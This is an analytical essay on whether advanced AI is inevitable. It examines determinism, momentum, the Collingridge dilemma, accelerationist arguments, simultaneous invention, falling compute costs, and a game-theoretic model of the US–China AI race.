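# Is Advanced AI Inevitable? Progress and Race Narratives and the Choices They Leave Out

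## What it means to call AI inevitable

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that some development will happen whatever people decide, or that nobody can prevent it. One example is "somebody will build AGI whatever we do", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Critics answer that such claims hide the choices that governments, companies and voters still have about how fast AI develops, in which direction, and who controls it. The dispute is older than AI. Historians and sociologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether technology follows its own course, and people debating AI now use the same terms.

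### Four claims in one sentence

"Somebody will build AGI whatever we do" can mean at least four things. Taken literally, it means that AGI will arrive whatever people choose. It can also mean that no feasible coalition of states and companies could stop it. Often the speaker means that restraint by a single company or country would change nothing. Sometimes the speaker is also making an unstated moral judgement that stopping AGI would be wrong.

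The literal reading is the hardest to support, because people have to design AGI, pay for it and supply it with electricity, and it would not appear if they all declined. A defender can reasonably mean that AGI would arrive whatever choices people might realistically make. Showing that would require comparisons, such as separate groups reaching the same invention independently or very different societies ending up with the same technology. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of Hughes's book *Networks of Power*, reports that inventors of early electrical equipment often found the same solution at the same time. But they were all working on the same known bottlenecks, so their agreement is little evidence of what would have happened if fewer people had tried. By contrast, criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, collects examples of premodern societies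 whose technologies diverged surprisingly, and infers that there are more viable paths than people tend to assume. How far such cases apply to modern industry is an open question.

Whether a coalition could stop AGI depends on politics and supply chains, including who would have to agree and whether they could detect and penalize cheating. It also depends on what counts as "feasible", since a coalition that looks impossible one year may look ordinary the next if there has been a serious accident.

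The claim that one actor's restraint would make little difference requires evidence about how many rivals there are, how close behind they are, and how they would react. This claim can be true even if a coalition could prevent advanced AI, so "our stopping would not help" does not imply "nobody can stop this". Suppose that five companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building AGI by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97 per cent. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84 per cent. If all five withdraw and nobody replaces them, it falls to zero.

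The numbers are invented, and real companies are not independent. They copy each other's results and hire each other's staff, so a leader's withdrawal might slow the others down. It might also push them to work faster. Even if restraint doesn't change whether AGI arrives, it could still affect when it arrives and with what safeguards.

Whether stopping would be wrong is a separate question from whether stopping is possible. Answering it requires an estimate of what AGI would bring and to whom, and a moral view for weighing those effects, so no fact about feasibility will settle it. Someone who argues at length that a halt would be immoral usually assumes that a halt is possible.

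### Technological determinism

The literal reading rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Allan Dafoe's 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism" and distinguishes a strong form of the view from a weak one. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and determines social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical development has the greater influence.

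Calling AI inevitable combines two separate ideas, that it is bound to arrive and that it will determine how society changes. Hughes (1994), in *Technological Momentum*, defines determinism as the belief that technical forces determine social and cultural changes, which is a claim about effects. One of Hughes's examples is the medievalist Lynn White, who traced feudalism to the stirrup. A reader could accept White's argument and still think that nobody was bound to invent the stirrup. Similarly, a person can expect AGI to remake society and still deny that it has to come.

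Few specialists accept the strong form. Historians and sociologists of technology now consider ideas of necessity and inevitability "laughable", according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*. Dafoe is more sympathetic. He thinks critics mostly use the word "determinism" to dismiss claims they dislike, and that determinists and their opponents may both be right at different scales. Someone observing one firm for five years sees the effects of arguments, budgets and accidents. Dafoe suggests that military and economic competition may cancel out those effects over centuries and across many states.

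An AI forecast can also include deterministic assumptions that nobody defends. Jedlička examines scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI systems, and finds that each harm leads to the next while nobody organises effectively against it. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI assumes "no external disruptions" other than limited resources. Such a model may be useful for other purposes, but it cannot show that AI will advance whatever people choose, because it leaves out their choices.

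Jedlička also uses the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound before. The belief that AGI is coming regardless could work similarly if it leads investors to fund AGI and regulators not to intervene. The prediction would then come true, even though different beliefs would have produced a different result.

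### Social shaping and momentum

The main rival to determinism is the social shaping of technology, the view that interest groups, laws, money and values influence which designs people build and keep. Its best-known case is the bicycle. Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied late nineteenth-century sports cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men. They found that each group posed different problems for manufacturers, who responded with different machines. People at the time could not tell which machines would survive. No single design was best, so the relative strength of these groups decided which ones did.

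Hughes's own research was on electricity. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated system with a few large power stations and cheap current. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities running 70 generating stations at ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light the office and read at home. London's supply was fragmented because Parliament, from 1882, had passed laws that kept it inside the boundaries of local governments, many of them medieval in origin, so that local authorities could go on regulating it. British engineers and physics were as good as any other country's.

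The very different electric power systems that London and Chicago built are strong evidence that politics shapes technology, but both cities still got electric power. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that AI must take its current form, with the same owners and uses. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI will arrive in some form. This limitation matters because the historians' rejection of inevitability rests in good part on cases like this one.

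Hughes came to think that both camps had missed the importance of time. *Technological Momentum* argues that a young technological system is mostly shaped by its surroundings, while a large, mature one does more of the shaping. Its example is the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), a holding company that General Electric established in 1905 to control and finance electric utilities. By the 1920s EBASCO rivalled a large railway company in capital, customers and influence over governments. Engineers had built careers on its methods, engineering schools trained people for it, and industries had interests tied to it. The system has no will of its own, but these commitments, which Hughes calls momentum, give many people reasons to keep it going.

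Momentum can carry a technology into uses nobody had planned. During the First World War, the German chemical company BASF built huge high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. When the war ended, the plants were underused and the specialists who ran them had too little work. The managers looked for new products that would use the same techniques. They turned first to synthetic methanol and then to petrol made from coal, which became the company's largest research investment of the Weimar years. The Nazi government later contracted for large amounts of the petrol.

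Yet momentum is not permanent. Hughes thought that only a very large historical event could break the momentum of a holding company like EBASCO, and the Great Depression was such an event. Public anger at the holding companies helped the Roosevelt administration pass a 1935 law that barred them from combining utilities that were not physically adjacent. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* has since extended Hughes's sequence beyond momentum to the later phases named in its title. If the theory is right, how true it is to call AI inevitable depends on when the claim is made. The claim would be least true at the beginning and would become truer with each data centre, trained engineer and dependent business, but it would never be entirely true.

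### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if choice is widest early on, acting early is difficult. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

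*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now that the damage is easy to see, the car is very hard to change. Americans built remote suburbs around it and dismantled their public transport, and the undated essay *Momentum* points out that the dense cities buses and trolleys once served well are no longer there to return to.

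Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail, so he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping several options open at once. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, shows at least the last two, since developers train it in expensive data centres full of specialised chips.

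Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it. Croy's answer is that prediction is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma much less severe. Knowledge of a technology's harms and the cost of changing it both rise over time, and there may be a period in between when people know enough to act and can still afford to. The dilemma does explain how an inevitability claim can seem reasonable at every date, since at first it seems too early to justify control and later it seems too late, so nobody ever has to defend the decision to go ahead.

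### Shared futures and the law-lag story

People commit to a technology long before they know its effects, partly because they share a picture of where it leads. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely shared picture that guides policy by showing a desirable future and the technology that brings it about. Such pictures differ between countries, which suggests that the technology alone does not determine them. They can also narrow competition. Genus and Stirling, describing Collingridge's view, explain that once a technology is fixed in everyone's image of the future, rivals compete to perfect the same path and stop exploring others.

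Jasanoff also named the law-lag narrative, the familiar story that technology always moves faster than the law and legislators respond late and confused. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm (2023) trace the idea back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century, and argue that it is wrong about AI. Governments had been promoting AI for years before ChatGPT became famous. Canada and France already had national AI strategies, and Britain offered tax breaks. In May 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Officials had also helped design the rules. The European Union's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, at least 26 of them tied to large technology companies, produced a checklist for companies to assess themselves.

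Doezema and Frahm show that governments were involved in AI's development. They do not quite show that law was keeping up, because a government can sponsor a technology early and restrain it late, and most of the measures they describe were subsidies or voluntary principles. Their larger complaint is that the law-lag story leads the public to discuss how fast regulators can catch up instead of whether it wants AI to transform society at all. But in one of their own examples, the story was used to put a halt on the agenda. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that planning had failed to keep pace and therefore demanded a six-month pause in the development of models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.

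### Foreclosure

Doezema and Frahm worry about foreclosure, the removal of an option from serious consideration before it has been judged on its merits. An option that is considered and then rejected has not been foreclosed. During the Second World War, engineers and physicists on the American atomic bomb project disagreed about how to cool their reactors. The engineers generally favoured helium or air, Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and Eugene Wigner recommended water, which the project eventually adopted. Bismuth was rejected, but it had an advocate and people could compare it with the alternatives. If the facts had changed, somebody could have revisited the reasons and reopened the question.

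*Prophets of Inevitability* criticises a Forbes article on electronic tracking devices. The article's writer, Ann Marsh, feared that the new systems might make everyone a slave of the state. New legislation would seem the natural next topic, but Marsh concluded that "the damned thing is practically here" and that the chips should fall where they may. Legislation dropped out of consideration because the technology was supposedly already on its way. Nobody had shown that a law would fail or cost too much, so there were no reasons on record for anyone to dispute later. Dotson (2015), who studies how citizens come to see some technologies as unavoidable, considers the antidemocratic slant of such thinking well established.

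The boundary is not always clear. Collingridge described energy planners who forecast rising demand and built large power stations to meet it, after which consumers used more electricity because it was available. The planners had nominally compared central supply with energy efficiency, but their forecasts already assumed the growth that the power stations would help to create, so efficiency was never fairly considered.

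An inevitability claim forecloses an option, such as a halt to AGI, when people accept the claim instead of investigating whether the option could work. If someone has carefully examined who would need to join a halt and found that they could not be brought together, setting the halt aside is a judgement on its merits rather than foreclosure, and a later finding can overturn it.

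## The view that AI progress cannot and should not be stopped

People who think nobody can stop AI often also think that nobody should try. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made both claims, one factual and one moral, when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026. Lifland (2026) quotes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and argues for a pause.

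Amodei favours some deliberate slowing. The fullest case against any slowing comes from the effective accelerationism movement and the investor Marc Andreessen. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has assembled the history that best supports the factual part of their case, the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped.

### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that started in 2022 and wants to speed up technology and markets, especially AI. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," says a founder who goes by Beff in a recorded conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

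*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out the theory behind the joke. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself in ways that draw energy from its surroundings. The movement's founders infer that the universe favours whatever captures more energy and copies itself better. They use this to explain the emergence of life, then intelligence, then companies and states that compete for resources. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too, since it moves resources towards whoever can use them. They argue that governments cannot steer such a system because officials see only part of it, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and any model simple enough for people to understand is too simple for a chaotic economy. The movement's manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, states more bluntly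 that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not ...".

The physics supports much less than this. A tendency that operates over billions of years is compatible with almost any decision about AI in the next fifty, since a civilisation that bans a technology goes on using energy. The argument that officials know too little is better, but it concerns whether a government can direct an economy towards good results, and banning one very expensive kind of computation takes far less knowledge. When the founders propose to follow the "will of the universe", they also treat a description of what the universe does as an instruction for what people should do. A reader objected beneath the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer and spends the appointment explaining how the nitrogen in her body will nourish other living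 things.

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Its argument is mainly economic. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Andreessen writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends. He argues that falling prices leave people with money to spend on new wants, and entrepreneurs hire people and machines to meet those wants. Because wants are endless, the process has no natural stopping point. This may well be right about demand, but it leaves open whether a government could interrupt the process and whether any particular product has to come out of it.

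### Simultaneous invention

The history of invention offers better evidence for the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor.

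Kelly built on their list in a 2009 essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly concedes that a real proof of inevitability would require rerunning history, so he turns to the closest substitute, cases where people worked in isolation, such as prehistory. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose separately in three regions of the Old World, and Kelly calculated that the order in which they appeared correlated at 0.93 across those regions, or 0.85 with the Americas included. Some of that agreement, as Kelly admits, arises because some inventions depend on others (people must make thread before they can weave textiles), but this doesn't explain all of it.

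A more modern case comes from the Second World War, when six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out the four-factor formula, which physicists use to tell whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Because the teams worked under wartime secrecy, the case partly answers the objection that inventors who reach the same result have often read the same journals, although all the teams started from the same published physics.

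But four of the six treated the formula only as theory. Two used it in experiments, and one of them built the bomb. Kelly concludes that although the formula was bound to appear, what people did with it was not inevitable, writing that "at the micro scale, volition rules." The transistor had a similar history. Two German physicists invented one at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris two months after Bell Labs did, but Westinghouse saw no market for it at home and closed the laboratory.

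Long lists of examples are also weak evidence of how common simultaneous invention is. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces this objection along with the sociologist Robert Merton's later count of 261 cases. Surveys are better evidence. In one that Kelly cites, 46 per cent of 1,718 American academic scientists said others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said it had happened three times or more, so duplication is ordinary. But the lists can only include inventions that somebody made, not those that were possible but that nobody made.

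The statistics that Kelly relies on allow for such gaps. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that in 1,546 cases, the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more independent discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly reasonably reads this as evidence that individual discoverers are replaceable. But a Poisson distribution also implies that nobody makes the discovery with probability e^−λ, where λ is the average number of people who would find it independently. If λ is 5, that chance is under 1 per cent. If λ is 1, it is about 37 per cent. An invention is therefore close to inevitable when many people are trying, and how many people try depends on money, law and fashion. For AGI, as in the earlier example of five companies, a joint withdrawal could change a great deal even though a single one would change little.

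Timing matters too. Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought that somebody else would have found relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly takes this to show that even a genius can get only slightly ahead of the inevitable, but ten years is a very long time for anyone deciding AI policy.

### The falling cost of a capability

Defenders of the inevitability claim argue that even if governments managed to delay a dangerous capability, they could not hold it back for long, because knowledge spreads and each capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Good data support this falling-cost argument.

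*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. It models capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

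At that sixfold yearly rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also get cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together the two trends would cut the cost about 61-fold in two years, so a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost around $16 million, which many more organisations could afford.

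The sixfold figure is uncertain, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates for the three model families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. After two years, the same capability could therefore need anywhere from 4 × 10^22 operations to the full 10^26. At threefold a year, the older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses, it would need 1.1 × 10^25.

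Their method also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, and there is now evidence against that. An earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, and together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. When they added other innovations from the published literature, the total gain for small models was still less than a hundredfold.

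Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at 2017 computing levels. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless treats the dependence on scale as settled, and concludes that even a sudden leap in algorithms would bring only limited gains until developers had enough computing power to exploit it.

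This weakens the falling-cost argument in two ways. First, a group with little computing power saves less than the sixfold rate suggests. Second, the savings depend on large developers continuing to run large experiments, because the gains appear in those experiments and researchers can test them there. The sixfold rate describes years in which those developers were increasing their spending. If governments slowed them down, the rate would probably fall, so one cannot argue that slowing them is pointless by assuming the rate will continue.

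The argument also explains the spread of a technology better than its first invention. Someone copying a technology already knows that it can be built, and often roughly how. More efficient algorithms do reduce the computation needed to reach new capabilities. If AGI needed 10^28 operations with today's methods, it would need 2.8 × 10^26 in two years at the same rate of improvement. But algorithms improve only while people keep doing the research, which a halt would restrict.

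A halt would become harder to enforce over time, because people do not forget published techniques and a legal limit fixed at 10^26 operations would catch less every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore concludes that monitoring must widen over time or start out wide. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban but a much smaller one for a pause of two or three years.

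### The cost of delay

The moral argument against slowing AI is independent of these claims. TechRadar quotes Andreessen as saying that AI can fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls a death that AI would have prevented, if people had not blocked it, "a form of murder". The same reasoning applies to wealth, since a year's delay postpones every later gain in income by a year.

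Leaving the word "murder" aside, Andreessen's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a technology would save lives from the day it arrives, people die because it arrives late. But his slogan leaves out the lives that a delay might save. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a one-year delay would give researchers time to make it safer. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or about one chance in 800. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that an extra year would do nothing to reduce it, should therefore oppose the delay. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent and expects a year of safety work to remove even a tenth of it should accept the delay.

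It also assumes that the benefits depend on developing AI as fast as possible. A writer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Even the most urgent pleas of 2026 tend to make an exception for these uses. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, begs frontier developers to stop, but agrees that advanced AI will save lives. Ralston argues that specialised models, such as those in self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do much of this without superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work). Ralston adds that the benefits of existing models have only begun to reach people.

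This reply seems right for car crashes but less certain for diseases that nobody understands, because a more general system might find cures that specialised ones would miss. In that case, a halt would lead to deaths that could have been prevented. Andreessen has since given some support to Ralston's point about existing models. According to the summary of *Beyond P(doom)*, his June 2026 conversation with Girishankar, he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation and infrastructure shortages. If licensing and old software keep AI out of hospitals, a more capable model next year will not save many patients that year. Some accelerationists even favour a measured pace. Rao (2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

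The argument that delay is harmful becomes much stronger if a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's survival, and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. On this account, investment and steadily improving chips drive AI progress, and investment is hard to restart once it stops because it depends on momentum and the mood of the markets.

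Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks a permanent stop is very unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares worrying about one to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If the technology is as good as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. Grace's argument is the stronger one. Funding recovered after the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, and wolajacy expects chips to keep improving during a pause, which would make restarting cheaper. A long delay is plausible, but it should be weighed against the benefits of a pause like any other harm rather than treated as an infinite loss.

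Other opponents of a slowdown question the motives of those proposing it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel finds much of the worry reasonable but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and elitism. That could be true of every company involved, and it would be a reason to keep them from writing the rules. But their motives don't affect whether a slowdown is possible or how many people would die because of it.

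### Unstoppable yet fragile

wolajacy is unusual in saying plainly that a pause would work, and would work too well. Most accelerationist writing treats progress as unstoppable in one sentence and easy to kill in the next. The founders' notes describe a drive as old as the universe, and also warn that over-regulation "slows down progress". In the 2023 conversation, a speaker complains of people who want to destroy the techno-capital machine and "give the keys to a few hall monitors". Andreessen's machine never ends, yet the manifesto, in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes, calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" to make sure that it doesn't. Similarly, AI can save lives "if we let it".

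Accelerationists also point to technologies that they believe regulation did stop. The introduction to a conversation with Andreessen on The a16z Show, his firm's podcast, includes the line "We said no to nuclear power, faster cars, and a space program." Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reports that the firm gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that works to elect legislators who favour AI. Spending that much to prevent AI laws suggests that the firm expects them to have an effect.

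This can be made consistent in at least two ways. Perhaps "unstoppable" means only that progress continues if people leave it alone. That fits "if we let it", but many things continue if nobody interferes, so the claim becomes advice not to interfere rather than a prediction. Or it might mean that governments can slow AI but cannot stop it, which is close to Kelly's view. This reading preserves the moral argument, because even a slowdown would lead to deaths, but it also grants that a slowdown is feasible, which is all that advocates of pacing need.

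The best way to resolve the contradiction is to read the claims as meaning that AI can be stopped in one country but not worldwide. A country's laws can drive out its own developers while the technology advances elsewhere. On this reading, the spending on elections also makes sense. The podcast's introduction suggests this view when it warns that regulation could decide which country wins.

This reading cannot support the charge of murder. If other countries will build the same systems anyway, they will produce the cures, perhaps somewhat later, and a country that holds back will lose only its lead and some income. People can be responsible for deaths caused by delay only if they can cause the delay. The reading also relies on a claim about foreign rivals, chiefly China, that no history of invention can establish. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the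 fear behind that claim, arguing that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI.

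## The view that the AI race must be won

The fear that a cautious America would lose to China has shaped US policy for several years. It rests on race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states or companies in which slowing down means losing. People who use this framing need not believe that AI progress is unstoppable. Most accept that the United States could hold back, but argue that doing so would leave the technology, and the power it brings, to a worse government.

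### The official case

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave an early and full statement of this view. Congress created the commission through a 2018 defence bill. Its 15 members were technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 the commissioners warned that China could become the world's leader in AI within a decade, and wrote that "we must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

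The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) qualifies the race metaphor, though. Its executive summary says the contest is "not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough, and its strategy chapter is titled *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*.

Both parties adopted this view. President Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and in his farewell address Biden insisted that "America — not China" must lead the world in AI, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

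The Trump administration dropped the earlier caution about comparing AI to the moon race. In July 2025 it published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) quotes the administration as saying that the United States and its allies had to win this race "just like we won the space race". Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said America had to win to remain the leading economic and military power.

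On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it the next day, he rejected a slowdown, citing the race with China. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a report on the ChinaTechNews site, he said the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He also argued that winning would itself help to address the technology's risks. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen".

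American officials have never agreed on what winning would mean. Under Biden, many feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad, and the government has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the repeated loosening of these controls as a sign that the United States does not consistently act like a country in a race. Delay also matters much more under the first definition, because arriving second could be a catastrophe if AGI brings permanent dominance, while a few months' delay would mean losing some market share if AI is mainly an export industry.

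### The competition argument

The best argument for this view is much older than Trump's slogan. It builds on Allan Dafoe's suggestion that military and economic competition can, over long periods, cancel out the effects of local choices. Societies want different things from technology, and some will adopt whatever makes them richer and better armed, even if they must sacrifice other values. Societies that refuse fall behind, and their rivals then conquer them, take their markets, or frighten them into copying. Eventually, most surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology, though nobody chose this outcome.

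Japan's rulers, for example, had tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to its ports. Within about twenty years, a new government had opened a railway and introduced conscription, largely to keep Western powers from doing to Japan what they had done to China.

On this view, a society's values last only if the people who hold them stay strong enough to protect them. Altman and Amodei have both made this argument about AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues against their position, reports that they think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. A government that shares this view can think it has a duty to compete even if it intensely dislikes the race.

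Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a reason that appeals to people who worry about accidents. In a 2024 essay, he argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country well ahead of its rival can use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment, while one level with its rival cannot. The leading country could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

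Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on many things going right. China would have to hold back while the United States approached a decisive advantage, although states have fought preventive wars over smaller shifts in power. Washington would then have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses, and care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home, so winning would not necessarily protect democratic values. Winning might also not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could preserve a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent.

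The broader historical argument seems right about long periods, but it is weak evidence about short ones. Japan's isolation ended badly for its rulers, but only after more than two hundred years. A country that delayed an AI model by one year might suffer no comparable harm, unless AI advances so fast that a year is decisive. The argument also depends on competitors being unable to agree to hold back together, since restraint puts a society at a disadvantage only when a rival does not show the same restraint.

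### When racing is rational

A simple game shows how much depends on that last assumption. Two countries each choose to race or to restrain themselves. Ignoring accidents, suppose that each country scores 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. A country does better by racing if its rival shows restraint (4 rather than 3) and also if its rival races (2 rather than 1). Racing is therefore always the better choice, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to the mutual racing that results. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it closely matches the official American case.

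Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that hurts everyone, such as people losing control of a superintelligent system. Let L be the expected loss to each country if anybody races. This is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm, so a 5 per cent chance of losing 40 gives L = 2. The payoffs to one country become:

| What happens | No accident risk | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
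| It races, its rival restrains | 4 | 2 |
| It restrains, its rival races | 1 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

When L = 2, restraint is the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing. The right choice therefore depends on q, the chance that the rival will restrain itself. The expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q)(1 − L) for restraint and q(4 − L) + (1 − q)(2 − L) for racing. Subtracting the second from the first gives qL − 1, so restraint is better whenever q exceeds 1/L, which is one half when L = 2.

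Suppose that each country sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Restraint then yields 1.4 on average and racing yields 1.2, so both hold back and each gets 3. If officials and commentators persuade each side that the other is less trustworthy, and the estimate falls to 40 per cent, restraint yields 0.6 and racing yields 0.8, so both race and each gets 0. If they persuade each side that the other will certainly race, q is zero and racing is the better choice however large L is. Each government would then see its rival racing and conclude that the warnings had been correct, even though neither country's technology or aims need have changed.

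These numbers are only illustrative, but they help show what the disagreement is about. If L is 1 or less, no level of trust makes restraint worthwhile, so the rival's intentions don't affect the choice. Trump's remark about things that won't happen amounts to a claim that L is small. Someone who thinks L is 10 should choose restraint even if there is only a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same.

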